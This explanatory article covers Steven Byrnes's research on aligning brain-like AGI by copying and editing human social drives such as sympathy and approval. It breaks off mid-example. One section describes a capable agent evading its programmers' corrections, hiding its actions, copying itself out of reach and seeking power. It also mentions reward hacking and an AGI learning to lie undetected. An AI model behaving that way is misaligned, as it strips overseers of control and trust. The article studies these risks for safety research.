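# Human innate drives as a basis for aligning artificial general intelligence

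## What innate drives are and why they matter for a safe AGI

Innate drives are the sources of reward and aversion that an animal gets from its genes rather than from learning, such as the pleasure of eating when hungry and the unpleasantness of pain. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI, so far hypothetical, that can learn and do nearly everything a capable person can, including long projects without supervision. Some researchers think that studying innate drives could help make AGI safe. If an AGI learned and made choices in roughly the way a human brain does, its programmers would have to write a substitute for innate drives, and the drives behind human compassion and norm-following would be an obvious thing to study first.

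The most developed version of this idea comes from Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, a research foundation in California. His account of the brain is a set of hypotheses, some of which other scientists reject, and he describes the AGI half of the project as unsolved. He wants to solve technical alignment, which he defines as the problem of building an AGI whose motivations are the ones its designers intended. This definition doesn't specify which motivations they should intend, whereas other researchers define an "aligned" AI as one that does what its supervisor wants, or one that shares humanity's values. Byrnes also distinguishes alignment from safety, which concerns what the AGI does. An AGI could have exactly the motivations its designers intended and still cause a catastrophe because they chose the wrong ones.

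### How a system learns from reward

Reinforcement learning is a way of learning from scores, called rewards. Someone who has just moved to a new town tries a noodle bar for lunch, and the soup is very good. Her good feeling is the reward, and the reward function is whatever in her brain makes hot soup on an empty stomach count as good. Over the following weeks, she also builds what researchers call a world model, which is a set of predictions about the town. She learns to expect that the noodle bar will be closed on Mondays and that the queue will be very long after half past twelve. Her world model improves whenever a prediction fails, whether or not anything pleasant happens.

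She also learns roughly how well each option tends to turn out, which is called a value function in the technical literature. On a rainy Monday she thinks of walking to the noodle bar, foresees a locked door, feels the idea lose its appeal and thinks of the bakery instead. When she plans like this, her world model predicts the likely consequences of a walk she has not taken, her value function scores them, and she acts on the idea that scores best.

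The estimates themselves learn from surprise. In a simple textbook version, which leaves out the discount that usually shrinks later rewards, the learner computes

error = reward received + estimated value of the new situation − estimated value of the old situation

and then moves the old estimate by some fraction of the error. Suppose she expected the noodle bar to be worth 4, the meal delivers 9, and nothing further follows from it. The error is +5, and if she learns at a rate of one fifth, her estimate rises from 4 to 5. A bad bowl the next day, worth 2, gives an error of −3 and brings the estimate down to 4.4. Because the value of the *next* situation counts too, the estimate spreads backwards in time, and after enough lunches the mere sight of the sign over the door is attractive. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay by an AI researcher sympathetic to Byrnes, recalls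 that the responses of some dopamine neurons closely parallel errors of this kind. That is good evidence that brains do something similar, though it leaves open what they count as rewarding in the first place.

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), his latest long restatement, Byrnes classifies an AGI built on the brain's principles as "actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning". The model is the picture of the town. The actor proposes what to do, and the critic estimates how good that would be. Hundreds of published algorithms fit this description, but Byrnes thinks the brain's algorithm differs from all of them.

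The learning algorithm does not determine what should be rewarded. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go, became very good at winning because its programmers rewarded wins. If they had rewarded losses, it would have become very good at losing. If every outcome earned zero reward, a system of this type would keep making random moves.

### Why a capable agent might not care about people

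Suppose a company wants an AI that makes money, so its programmers reward it for increasing a bank balance. Byrnes expects this to work for a while, as the system learns to sell things. Later, with a better world model, it finds that it can also raise the balance by borrowing money or breaking into the bank's website. The reward function allows this even though the programmers did not want it. Small versions of this problem have already occurred. In a boat-racing video game, a learning agent scored points by going in circles and never finished the course.

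Programmers can easily fix the boat agent by switching it off, changing the reward and trying again. Byrnes argues that this stops working once an agent is competent enough. An agent that plans well enough, and knows that its programmers will edit it if they dislike what it is doing, will plan around the edit as it would any other obstacle. It has a reason to hide what it is doing and to put copies of itself where nobody can reach them. If he is right, a long run of successful products would be weak evidence that the next, more capable one is safe.

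An AGI can seek power even if nobody programs it to want power. An agent whose goal is to have a large bank balance next year will do better if it has money, computers and influence, and will do badly if someone turns it off before then. The same is true of an agent whose goal is a better solar cell or a cure for a disease. AI safety researchers use the term instrumental convergence for this tendency of very different goals to favour the same means. Such an agent treats people only as a help or hindrance to its plans, unless something in its motivation makes their welfare matter to it in itself.

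Byrnes uses high-functioning sociopaths to argue that an agent could be clever enough to run a company and still fail to see that it ought to care. They can correctly answer questions about honour and justice but feel no pull to act on the answers. The example is partly anecdotal, since he draws on people he has known, and he grants that sociopaths have some social instincts, since they find people more interesting to manipulate than toys. It therefore does not prove that a mind with no social motivation could be generally intelligent, but it does make it hard to believe that understanding ethics always comes with wanting to be ethical.

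Instrumental convergence applies only to desires about how the future turns out, which Byrnes calls consequentialist. It applies most strongly to desires about outcomes weeks or months ahead, because the agent then has time to gain power and use it. A desire to be honest in the present conversation, for example, gives an agent no reason to seize a data centre. Byrnes does not conclude that programmers should leave out consequentialist desires, because he thinks an agent without them would accomplish little and would lose to a rival's agent that had them. People have both kinds of desire, and they have built science and a world economy.

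### Hunger, restaurants and fairness

A person's pleasure in eating when hungry is an innate drive. If she later wants to open a restaurant, that is a learned desire. Her genes don't specify anything about restaurants, and the desire grew out of many rewarding experiences with food and probably with people's approval. It also depends on concepts such as *lease* and *menu*, which exist only in her learned picture of the world. The desire can even override the drive it partly came from, as when she works through a lunch shift without eating.

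She also thinks that the kitchen staff should get a share of the tips because that is fair. Fairness is an abstract value because it applies even to restaurants she will never visit, and she can argue about it with people who disagree. Byrnes holds that this value, too, ultimately depends on innate drives. He imagines someone who insists that you ought to put pebbles in your ears, and whose only reason is that your ears have no pebbles in them and should. This persuades nobody, because it does not connect to anything the listener already finds motivating. Reasons for fairness can persuade, he argues, because they ultimately connect to a set of innate social drives. He does not claim that the brain has a fairness circuit, and he does not expect innate circuits to correspond neatly to English words for feelings. Other researchers think values come from experience, or from the human text that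 language models learn from.

The same behaviour can come from an innate drive or a learned strategy, and it may be hard to tell which from the outside. Byrnes uses curiosity as an example. A young AGI that knows nothing probably needs an innate reward for finding things out, or it would never get started. A mature one could seek out information just as eagerly because it has learned that information helps with a goal such as improving solar cells. The difference is mostly harmless for curiosity but not for kindness, because an agent that treats people well to win allies has no reason to continue once it no longer needs them.

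### The Learning Subsystem and the Steering Subsystem

If innate drives are the brain's reward function, some part of the brain must implement them. Byrnes's preprint *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) divides the brain into two subsystems. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, the striatum and the amygdala, runs learning algorithms that start from a random state. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, contains logic that the genes specify.

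Byrnes thinks that more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume "learns from scratch", meaning that its early output is useless to the infant and becomes useful through experience. He also applies the phrase to a blank memory stick, which is of no use to its owner until something has been written to it. These parts of the brain are not a blank slate in the usual sense, because the genes have to supply the learning algorithm's architecture and its rules for changing itself.

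The Steering Subsystem can produce some behaviors on its own. In mice, a brainstem circuit makes the animal run when a dark shape expands overhead, which often means a bird of prey. This circuit needs its own visual system, the superior colliculus, which is also in the brainstem. According to Byrnes, the visual cortex may well learn to represent approaching birds, but the genome cannot connect the relevant neurons to the legs in advance because learning determines which neurons those are.

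The Steering Subsystem shapes the rest of behaviour by sending reward and other training signals to the Learning Subsystem. On this account, a squirrel's cortex and a person's cortex are fairly similar learning machines. The squirrel learns to bury nuts and the person learns social manoeuvring largely because different things reward them.

The argument about birds is difficult to apply to social life. Asterisk describes a researcher who makes a mistake in front of a scientist he admires and feels ashamed. Something innate presumably produced the bad feeling, but the hypothalamus has no concept of a scientist or a mistake. Any theory of innate social drives has to solve this symbol grounding problem by explaining how fixed circuits can respond to learned concepts that carry no labels.

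This picture of the brain is simplified and contested. Many evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, hold that evolution built specialised modules into the cortex. Other scientists suppose that evolution has in effect trained the cortex before birth. A foal can walk within an hour, which seems to support this view, but Byrnes replies that reflexes outside the cortex could control the walking while the cortex is still learning. The border between the two parts is also blurred. Rats become more aggressive as they win more fights, and the change appears in the hypothalamus, which is supposed not to learn. Byrnes compares this change to a counter going up by one. The comparison is reasonable, but it shows that the division depends on what counts as learning.

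Asterisk calls the theory "far from validated in its details" but finds support for it in a 2023 study. Fei Chen and colleagues reported that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. One would expect this if evolution had put its species-specific instructions there, but also because these regions manage breathing, temperature, hormones and sleep. The finding is therefore only weak evidence about whether the cortex starts out untrained.

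### Brain-like AGI and language models

In *What's the problem & Why work on it now?*, the opening of his introductory series, Byrnes defines brain-like AGI as algorithms with a big-picture similarity to the key ingredients of human intelligence, whether researchers copy them from the brain or arrive at them independently. No such system exists. Byrnes guesses that a superintelligent one will appear in 5 to 25 years, but says it could be sooner or later.

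Developers of today's language models, by contrast, first train them to predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of text, most of it written by people. They then use reinforcement learning to reward answers that people rate highly or that pass an automatic check, such as a test of whether code runs. By that point, the model has already absorbed a great deal of human knowledge and of the ways people behave in writing. A brain-like AGI would have no such head start. Its reward function would operate from the beginning, while the AGI was still learning what the world contains, and the AGI would keep learning for as long as it ran. According to Asterisk, current AI systems do not learn continuously in this full sense.

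Byrnes thinks that language models more or less follow instructions in a common-sense way because they imitate human text, and that brain-like AGI will not have this advantage. He also expects language models to level off before they become AGI. Many AI researchers disagree, and if they are right, his model of the brain has little to offer AI safety, according to Asterisk. That seems slightly too strong. Developers now also train language models with reinforcement learning, and the more of a system's behaviour comes from reward, the more it matters what the reward is for. But the case for studying human drives is strongest if AGI turns out to be brain-like.

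### What to put in the reward function

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* starts with a scenario in which someone has discovered how the cortex produces intelligence, the resulting AGI is powerful and ruthless, and its programmers ask Byrnes what code to write. He thinks the choice of reward function is by far their most important way to intervene, though the training environment would matter too.

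Programmers would probably have to include some innate drives, because without curiosity, and perhaps a tendency to attend to human speech, the system might never become intelligent. They could choose the rest freely, and under commercial pressure they would likely reward the system for doing whatever the product was meant to do. It would lack the social drives unless somebody understood how they worked and deliberately built them in.

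Neuroscience cannot yet specify the brain's reward function. *Challenges for Safe and Beneficial Brain Like AGI*, a talk at the Foresight Institute, points out that many papers cover how reward signals change a learning system through dopamine, but far fewer cover what the reward function is. One open question is what sort of reward function, combined with a life's experience, would produce a sense of fairness or a desire for revenge. Byrnes has proposed two partial answers: Sympathy Reward, which concerns how other people seem to feel in general, and Approval Reward, which concerns how they seem to feel about oneself.

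Programmers could use knowledge of human drives to choose a reward function only if someone could describe those drives precisely enough to turn them into code. The drives would also have to be a major cause of human kindness, and have the same effect in a machine that has no human body or childhood and may become far more powerful than anyone around it.

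## The case for building AGI on edited human social drives

Nobody can yet describe human social drives precisely enough to program them. Byrnes thinks researchers should try anyway, and his reason is a short argument that he gives twice in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. Written out as premises, it goes like this:

1. If people are capable of acting in ways that lead to a good future, then AGIs that are sufficiently like people are probably capable of it too.
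2. If people are not capable of it, humanity is doomed whatever anyone does.
3. So either a human-like AGI could probably lead to a good future, or no plan could.

This argument is about what is possible, so someone could accept all of it and still think that most human-like AGIs would be a disaster.

### What people can do, and which people

The claim that humanity is doomed if people are not capable of bringing about a good future is close to true by definition, although it sounds too strong. People might ruin the future if left to themselves and still build a machine with quite different motives that would do better, but building it would itself be a way for people to bring about a good future. This weakens the rest of the argument, because the ways in which people might succeed now include some in which human kindness plays little part. A human-like AGI could in principle also succeed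 by building such a machine, but its compassion might have little to do with that success.

Some supporters of human-like AGI doubt that people can manage on their own. David Jilk, in his prize competition essay *Develop Anthropomorphic AGI to Save Humanity from Itself*, thinks they will probably fail. He quotes Martin Hellman's estimate that nuclear war has a 1 per cent chance of breaking out each year. At that rate, the chance of avoiding it for 78 years is about 46 per cent (0.99^78), and engineered diseases further reduce the chance of avoiding catastrophe. Jilk hopes that a human-like AGI could control these threats, because it could copy itself, send itself anywhere at the speed of light and survive on very little. Unlike Byrnes, who reasons from what people can do, Jilk relies on human motives working better in software than they have in people, although nobody has ever observed them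 in software.

Most of the uncertainty is about what counts as "sufficiently like people". A perfect copy of a kind person's mind, living as she had lived, would presumably behave as she did, but nobody can make one. Programmers would build something that resembles people in some respects, and they would have to know which respects matter. One reader of Jilk's essay objected that an AI could be very close to a human mind and still resemble a patient with paranoid delusions, only millions of times faster. A slightly better version might be sane enough to do useful AI research and still have an insane plan for making AI safe. Byrnes accepts a milder form of this objection, writing that some people are helping with the problem while others are making it worse, so it isn't enough to know how people in general work.

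It's also unclear how much credit individuals deserve for good outcomes. The same reader pointed out that a laboratory can remove a colleague who becomes delusional, and a team can stop any one member from taking over the world. One of Jilk's former co-authors has given up the position, partly because people are not reliably good outside the societies that restrain them. He adds that many ordinary people with normal social instincts have taken part in genocide and slavery, some because they convinced themselves that the victims started it and others because they feared for their families.

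A similar disagreement came up about driving. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes says that a person can learn to drive after a week of messing around, using a brain that evolved long before cars. A reader replied that the learner has grown up watching people drive, and that engineers have spent a century redesigning cars, roads and signs to suit human abilities. Honesty may likewise depend on courts, newspapers and neighbours, which people have slowly adapted to human weaknesses.

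But institutions depend on people who have social drives. If no judge cared about fairness, verdicts would go to whoever paid most, and there would be nobody to appeal to. Social drives are therefore probably necessary for the good things people have done together, even if they are not enough. This is a good reason for Byrnes to study the drives, but a much weaker reason to expect that a single AGI would behave well because it had them, particularly if it were too powerful for anyone to restrain.

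### Controlled AGI and social-instinct AGI

Byrnes sees two broad ways to make a brain-like AGI safe, which differ in why people would trust it. People would trust a *controlled AGI* because its designers had chosen and installed its specific goals. Those goals might be to design a better solar cell without catastrophic side effects, to do whatever its owner asks, or to work out somebody's deepest values and act on them. Most existing proposals for safe AGI are of this kind. The designers of a *social-instinct AGI* would not know its goals in detail, but they would trust it because they knew which innate drives those goals had developed from, and because similar drives lead people to behave altruistically, at least sometimes.

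Nature contains no example of a controlled AGI, and nobody knows whether one can be built. But Byrnes writes in *Reward Function Design* that human social instincts seem to be an existence proof that a reward function can produce an agent that isn't ruthless. This contrast is weak evidence on its own, since many things that work, such as bicycles, have no precedent in nature. Language models that follow instructions might also look like an artificial precedent for control, though Byrnes attributes their good behaviour to their imitation of human text.

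Byrnes has a more specific reason to doubt that designers could install a goal of their choice. *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 15. Conclusion*, which he revised in January 2026, considers an AGI that has learned the concept of being helpful from labelled examples and has come to like it. The AGI might then have to decide whether it would be helpful to talk a religious fundamentalist out of believing in a false god. Doing so fits some of what people associate with helpfulness and conflicts with the rest, so the examples don't settle the question. An AGI inventing new technologies would face many such cases, and Byrnes has no great ideas for how it should refine its concepts when it does. He thinks he might be able to make an AGI pursue something simple and concrete, or something about people's feelings, but he doesn't know how to make it pursue what an idealised version of humanity would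 want if it knew more.

For these reasons, Byrnes is now much more pessimistic about controlled AGI than about social-instinct AGI. He still recommends that researchers work on both, since nobody knows whether either is feasible, or which would be more desirable once the details were worked out. The two approaches can also support each other. The designers of a social-instinct AGI would want tools for inspecting and correcting its goals while debugging it. The designers of an AGI with one narrow task might add social drives as a safeguard against unforeseen behaviour. In his ratings of open research problems, Byrnes gives five stars out of five both to reverse-engineering human social instincts and to refining concepts in unfamiliar cases.

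Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularise the term AGI, told Byrnes that he thought human-like social instincts had the best odds of success. He wants to build AGIs focused on compassion and unconditional love, which he considers a version of the same idea. But he added that a compassionate AGI would also need a reasonable amount of corrigibility, roughly a willingness to accept help and correction from people. He thought much of this would have to come from parts of the design unrelated to whether compassion is the AGI's main motive.

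### Suitable drives plus suitable experience

Byrnes summarises his proposal in a formula, which he admits is somewhat oversimplified:

suitable innate social drives + suitable life experience = an AGI with prosocial goals and values

*Prosocial* here means roughly that the AGI cares about other people and wants to help them. The plus sign means both ingredients are necessary. Drives alone are not goals. Hunger, for example, is not a plan to open a restaurant. Experience alone might teach the AGI a great deal about people without making it care about them. The same loving upbringing, for example, has very different results in a child and in a chimpanzee.

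The programmers would control only the first part of the AGI's experience, because a brain-like AGI would keep learning from the real world after they released it. Byrnes compares it to children who behave as their parents wish until they move to a distant city and find that other habits suit them better. He starts by assuming that the early environment eventually stops mattering, and that the AGI settles into whatever behavior suits its innate drives in the real world. If he is right, the choice of drives matters even more.

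He then qualifies the assumption. People who grow up in very different cultures have different ideas of a good life, and they do not live long enough to try all the alternatives. An AGI might also do something irreversible while it was young. And because its code is easier to change than a brain, it might make its early desires permanent.

The programmers could also use software that recognises particular faces in a video to choose whom the AGI admires, a choice parents cannot make for their teenager. Byrnes thinks that an AGI might run a thousand times faster than a human brain, so it could get about twenty years of experience in a week, but only if it did not have to wait for people to talk to it. He therefore suggests that it could do most of its social learning from videos. An AGI could learn to sympathise with people by watching them, but it could not learn to want their approval that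 way, because the people in a video are not reacting to it. For that, someone would have to talk to it, set it problems and tell it when it had done well.

### Removing spite and keeping compassion

Byrnes wants to copy only some human social drives. He would rather not build an AGI with bloodlust, teenage angst or a craving for status. He wants to keep Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward, which make it pleasant to think that our friends are happy and that they like us. He believes each has a counterpart for enemies. *Schadenfreude Reward* makes it pleasant to think that an enemy is suffering, and *Provocation Reward* makes people want to pick fights.

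On his account, the brain in effect keeps a setting, from friend to enemy, for each person one knows. An AGI's programmers could fix this setting on the friendly side for everyone, so that the two hostile drives would never activate. He suspects that different groups of cells in the hypothalamus handle the friendly and hostile drives, which would make it easier to remove the hostile pair and keep the friendly one. Nobody has yet shown this, and he allows that other pairs of good and bad instincts may be impossible to separate.

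Byrnes thinks an AGI without spite would still stop bullies, because sympathy for the victims, together with some planning, is enough of a reason to do so. He is more concerned that removing spite could interfere with empathy. He thinks that when we understand another person's feelings, our brain briefly simulates them. An AGI with no capacity for spite might be unable to simulate a spiteful person, and the mechanism that produces its sympathy might then go wrong. The programmers might have to leave a very small amount of spite in the AGI, include it only during training, or find a substitute that doesn't resemble anything in the brain. Byrnes doesn't know which of these would work.

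The craving for status may be harder to remove than spite. Byrnes believes that sympathy and the wish for approval come from the same circuits, which respond differently depending on whether the other person is thinking about us. If so, programmers could not simply delete one and keep the other. Byrnes also wants to keep the wish for approval, because an AGI with only sympathy might want people to feel pleasure by any means available, such as strapping them to tables and giving them heroin. He relies on the wish for approval to counteract this, since in people it grows into pride in being honest and respecting what others want. But it also grows into wanting to look impressive, so an AGI that takes pride in its honesty might also care a great deal about its reputation.

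He would also leave out lust, play, loneliness and the wish to be feared, since he sees no use for them in making an AGI safe. People sometimes tell him that an AGI would have to love humanity. He replies that the mechanism of companionate love probably doesn't differ in any interesting way from those of sympathy and approval, so leaving it out would lose little.

Byrnes would make at least one drive stronger than it is in most people, namely the discomfort of being confused and the pleasure of understanding something. Any capable agent will try to avoid confusion, but this drive may also encourage honesty. Byrnes suspects, partly from his own case, that someone who loves working things out tends to admire others who do the same, and so comes to take pride in telling the truth even when it annoys people. He wants an AGI to have this trait so that it will give its honest opinion about how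 to handle more dangerous AIs. He is aware that he is proposing to copy part of his own temperament, and says he would never have thought of such a roundabout way of making an AGI honest without a human example to study.

### An easy safety argument and a hard one

After building a social-instinct AGI, its designers would have to persuade themselves and others that it was safe. Byrnes describes an easy way and a hard way to do this. The easy way is to argue that the AGI is within the human range in every respect, so everything we know about how people behave also applies to it. The designers would not need to know how compassion develops, just as an employer can hire someone with good references without knowing what makes people honest.

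Byrnes thinks we almost certainly won't be able to make this argument, because an AGI is unlikely to grow up with a human body in a human community, and neuroscientists are unlikely to work out every circuit behind human social instincts. He suggests they might more realistically understand the 20 per cent of the circuitry that accounts for 80 per cent of our social intuitions, without knowing what the rest had been preventing. The AGI might also have ten times as many virtual neurons as would fit in a human skull. He sees no obvious connection between intelligence and kindness among people. The mathematician Emmy Noether was very clever and by all accounts very good. William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the invention of the transistor, was also very clever, but he spent his later years promoting racist theories. Even if there were a clear connection, Byrnes would hesitate to extend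 it to a mind far outside the human range.

Each edit to the drives may make the AGI nicer, but it also weakens the simplest argument for this approach, because human behaviour becomes a less reliable guide to what the AGI will do. For example, nobody has ever met an adult who has ordinary compassion, is incapable of spite and admires only people chosen by engineers.

The hard argument requires a theory of how innate social drives combine with life experience to produce moral intuitions. With such a theory, designers could predict the effect of a combination of drives and experiences that no person has ever had. Byrnes says this would take a textbook, which nobody has written. He wants to contribute by studying personality. He thinks people differ partly because their genes give them innate drives of different strengths. He compares the genes to an AGI's source code and the adult to the trained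 system. For example, some adults respect other people's preferences and others override them. If researchers could trace such differences to particular drives, they would have some idea of what happens when a programmer strengthens or weakens a drive.

The designers could also inspect the AGI's internal workings and test it in a sealed environment. Byrnes thinks both would help but doubts they would be enough without the theory. In an early sketch of the idea, he also worried that researchers might be unable to confirm they had found the right algorithms until they had an AGI to test them on. Psychology and neuroscience can rule out many wrong answers before then, but several theories might fit everything we know about people yet make different predictions about an AGI.

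### Earlier versions of the idea

Nick Bostrom considered a similar approach, which he called "associative value accretion", in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). People acquire many of their goals during their lives because they are innately disposed to react to experience in certain ways. An AI with the same dispositions might in principle acquire human-like goals. Bostrom expected the dispositions to be complex and difficult to copy, and he warned that an AI with a poor copy might generalise differently from people and end up with goals nobody intended. Byrnes hopes that the important parts are simple enough to copy, but he has not shown that Bostrom was wrong.

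In *Mammalian Value Systems*, Sarma and Hay (2016) drew on affective neuroscience, the study of the brain systems behind emotions. They distinguished anthropomorphic *bias*, the mistake of assuming that any AI will behave like a person, from anthropomorphic *design*, the deliberate building of a particular AI that shares important features with the human mind. They suggested that human values have three sources: values we share with other mammals, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural evolution. For the mammalian part, they used the seven emotional systems that Jaak Panksepp and Lucy Biven identify in all mammals: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. These systems depend largely on regions below the cortex.

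Sarma and Hay were mainly thinking of an AI that works out what people want by watching them. It has to start with some guess, and a better guess lets it learn from fewer examples and make fewer harmful mistakes. They imagine a household robot that correctly infers that the family's pet would be nutritious but does not realise that the family loves it. Suppose the robot sees a child stroking the dog, which is three times as likely if the dog is a companion as it is if the dog is food. By Bayes' rule, each such observation triples the odds that the dog is a companion. If the robot starts with even odds, it needs five observations to exceed odds of 100 to 1. If it already knows that mammals form attachments, and so starts at 40 to 1, it needs only one.

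An AI could use such a list in two ways, which Sarma and Hay do not always distinguish. It might treat the list as a guess about what people want, in which case the list should include rage and lust, since people have those feelings. An AI that understands compassion in this way may not be compassionate itself. Sarma and Hay also describe a second use, in which the AI's own goals combine mammalian values with artificial cognition. Byrnes's proposal takes this second approach, so he must decide which drives to leave out, since few people would want an AGI to have its own rage.

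Sarma, Safron and Hay (2018) proposed a revised breakdown of human values in *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety*. They kept the reward systems common to all mammals, suggested that curiosity might belong with them, and added a category for reward systems that take a special form in humans, such as those behind group loyalty, storytelling and gift-giving. They attributed the remaining values to cultural inheritance and people's deliberation about what they value. This is closer to what Byrnes needs, because he wants to explain fairness and pride, and the drives we share with rats would probably not be enough.

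They also recognised that much of the psychology they hoped to use might be wrong. *AI Safety and Reproducibility* (Sarma, Hay and Safron, 2017) had already addressed this problem, and the 2018 paper recommends a programme to repeat important studies as the most urgent next step. This seems right, because if the robot started out 40 to 1 in favour of something false, it would need more evidence to correct itself than if it had started with no opinion. An error in an AGI's reward function might be worse, because the AGI would have no particular reason to correct it.

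Jilk and three colleagues came closest to Byrnes's proposal in 2017. They argued that reasoning about an AI as if it were a person is usually a mistake but is appropriate when the AI imitates the essential computations of human thought. According to Byrnes, they wanted to reverse-engineer human social instincts, install them in the AGI and only then raise it among people. They also suggested that an AGI might need social drives to become intelligent. If so, companies would have a commercial reason to include them. But the AGI may need only an interest in other people, and Byrnes's example of the clever sociopath suggests that someone can have that interest without much compassion.

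In his later essay, Jilk mentions that Bostrom repeatedly described brain-like AGI as perhaps the most dangerous kind. He replies that Bostrom was writing when researchers still hoped to *prove* that an AGI was safe. Since nobody now expects a proof, Jilk would rather have a kind of AGI that humanity has long experience with. That experience is less useful if the AGI is outside the human range, and Jilk does not explain in any detail how to build one that stays inside it.

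Byrnes partly shares Bostrom's worry. He gives *minus* five stars to research on how the cortex learns, because he wants people to know how to use a brain-like AGI safely long before they know how to build one. He thinks research on social instincts does little to bring AGI closer, so people who disagree about almost everything else could support it.

### A field of reward function design

Very few people are working on the problem. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes says a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably spend a few paragraphs on what the reward function should be and the rest on how to maximise it. He complains that Yann LeCun, Jeff Hawkins, David Silver and Richard Sutton, who all hope to build AGI of roughly this type, have published only brief and flawed suggestions about what should motivate it. He still credits them for suggesting anything,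 since most of their colleagues have not.

Existing work includes rewards for curiosity and methods for inferring a reward function from someone's behaviour. According to *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 15. Conclusion*, the field does not yet have the theoretical language to explain how human social instincts work. Byrnes cites an estimate that the world spends about $150 million a year on AGI safety, and he thinks well under 1 per cent of it goes to technical alignment research unrelated to language models.

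One reader of his 2025 proposal thought the new field should also cover language models. Developers now often write a document describing how they want a model to behave and have another language model score its answers against that document. The reader argued that this raises many of the same questions about what to reward, even though the rewards come from a different source. If so, research on reward functions would be useful even if nobody builds a brain-like AGI.

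Byrnes uses lying to illustrate the difficulty. It seems better to punish an AGI for lying than for getting caught, but a reward function can respond only to detected lies, so in practice the two punishments are the same, and the AGI may learn to lie more carefully. Parents, too, can punish only the lies they find out about, yet many children grow up to be honest even when nobody could catch them. Byrnes wants to know what in their innate drives makes this possible.

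## How compassion and the wish for approval might work in the brain

Any explanation of why children become honest or kind has to connect innate circuits to the things people say to each other. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* gives an example in which your friend Jun tells you that Xiu thinks you are cute. If he had named Fang instead, you might have felt something different, although the two sentences are almost identical and involve much the same parts of the cortex. Byrnes describes what your cortex has learned about Xiu and Fang as a vast list of entries such as "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823", none of which has a label that the genome could specify in advance.

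This is the symbol grounding problem. The genome can't wire the neurons for Xiu to the hypothalamus, for the same reason that it couldn't wire up the visual cortex's concept of an approaching bird. Learning to react to Xiu is only part of the explanation. A learning algorithm needs a signal that indicates when the reaction is right, so a full explanation must include the source of that signal.

Byrnes concedes a third possible answer, that the cortex does not learn from scratch. His hypothesis will therefore mainly interest readers who already accept his division of the brain into a part that learns and a part that steers. He had been stuck on the problem since 2019, and in 2024 he published his first full answer, which has four ingredients.

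### Detectors for other people

The first ingredient is a set of crude innate detectors in the Steering Subsystem (mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem). A spider detector, for example, responds to simple patterns of shape and motion, so it will probably react to a centipede and miss a spider that is sitting still.

Byrnes thinks that nearly all animals have similar detectors for members of their own species. He infers this from how they mate with, fight, herd with and look after their own kind, and do not treat anything else the same way. In people, the detectors would respond to faces, human voices, touch and the way a person walks. On his account, they all switch on a single signal, which he labels "thinking of a conspecific" (another member of the same species) and describes in his latest revision as a reflex of attention. It is called the *person signal* here for short.

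Nobody has found the person signal. Byrnes guesses that it comes from one of the small groups of cells in the medial preoptic hypothalamus, since many of those groups are involved in social behaviour. To find it, he suggests that researchers first locate one of the detectors, such as the one for faces, then trace its outputs and study each target in turn. A group of cells that received signals from the face, voice and touch detectors would be a very good candidate.

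Even the first step may be hard. Byrnes expects the visual detectors to be in the superior colliculus but is not certain, and he distrusts some of the methods in the published studies. A complete wiring diagram of a mouse's brain would make the tracing much easier, and he thinks one is only years away.

### From seeing a person to thinking of one

People also get nervous when told there is a spider behind them, which a detector that responds only to the sight of a spider cannot explain. Byrnes's second ingredient is a "short-term predictor", a small learning circuit that is probably in or near the amygdala. It receives information about what the cortex is currently representing and predicts whether the Steering Subsystem is about to react. When the prediction is wrong, the error changes the circuit's connections. After a few encounters with spiders, it has learned that the word "spider",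 the look of a web and a certain corner of the basement tend to come before a jolt of alarm.

The predictor can also set off the reaction it predicts. If its prediction of alarm is strong enough, the Steering Subsystem produces alarm even though no detector has fired. In the same way, the person signal can come on when you just think about a friend who is far away.

Byrnes explains why a brain would need this in *Social drives 1* (2025). If only the sight of a spider were unpleasant, you would soon learn to end the unpleasantness by closing your eyes. Some fear might carry over at first from seen spiders to unseen ones, but it would fade as your brain learned the difference through ordinary learning. The predictor prevents this because it acts *before* the reward. It makes the belief that a spider is nearby unpleasant in itself, so closing your eyes does not help.

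This means that people can get a reward just by thinking. For example, someone important might say something confusing to you, and an hour later you realise it was a compliment. You feel the pleasure when you understand the remark, even if you are alone by then.

### What the predictor should learn from

A predictor that learned from whatever happened to be in the cortex would learn many false associations. Byrnes imagines a spider appearing at the edge of someone's vision while she is daydreaming about Taylor Swift. If her predictor updated immediately, she might become afraid of Taylor Swift.

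His third ingredient is control over attention and learning. The spider detector turns her eyes and head towards the spider and forces her cortex to attend to what she is seeing, which pushes out the daydream. The Steering Subsystem can also change how fast a predictor learns, or stop it from learning altogether. For example, a predictor might learn only while she is paying attention to what is in front of her. It would still make predictions during a daydream, but it would not learn from the daydream.

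One reader objected that this isn't selective enough. If a spider drops onto an old exercise bike, you have to look at the bike too, yet people don't become afraid of exercise bikes. Byrnes partly accepted the objection. He thinks the predictor does learn something about the bike, but that one occasion produces a fear too weak to notice. If spiders jumped out of five different bikes in a few months, he would expect the fear to be obvious. The reply is reasonable, but it makes this part of the hypothesis hard to test because it allows for almost any amount of accidental learning after one event.

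### Reading another person's feelings

The first three ingredients let the Steering Subsystem detect that you are thinking about a person. To produce compassion, it also needs information about how that person feels, which the fourth ingredient provides.

The cortex learns concepts such as stress and pleasure partly from signals from inside the body, such as a pounding heart or an aching stomach. It also learns what accompanies these feelings, so a child who often notices herself smiling when she is pleased will connect smiles with pleasure. Most of the time, her concepts of feelings follow the state of her own body.

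Byrnes proposes that one set of predictors receives only these concepts. One of them learns which concept tends to be active when her body is actually aroused, meaning alert and keyed up. Learning that feeling stressed predicts being stressed is useful because the concept of stress started out as an unlabelled pattern in the cortex, and the predictor in effect gives it a label that the Steering Subsystem can read.

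Now suppose that Zoe walks into your office looking tense. Byrnes thinks that the following happens in a fraction of a second:

1. Your detectors respond to her face, and the person signal comes on.
2. Your attention goes to Zoe and away from your own body.
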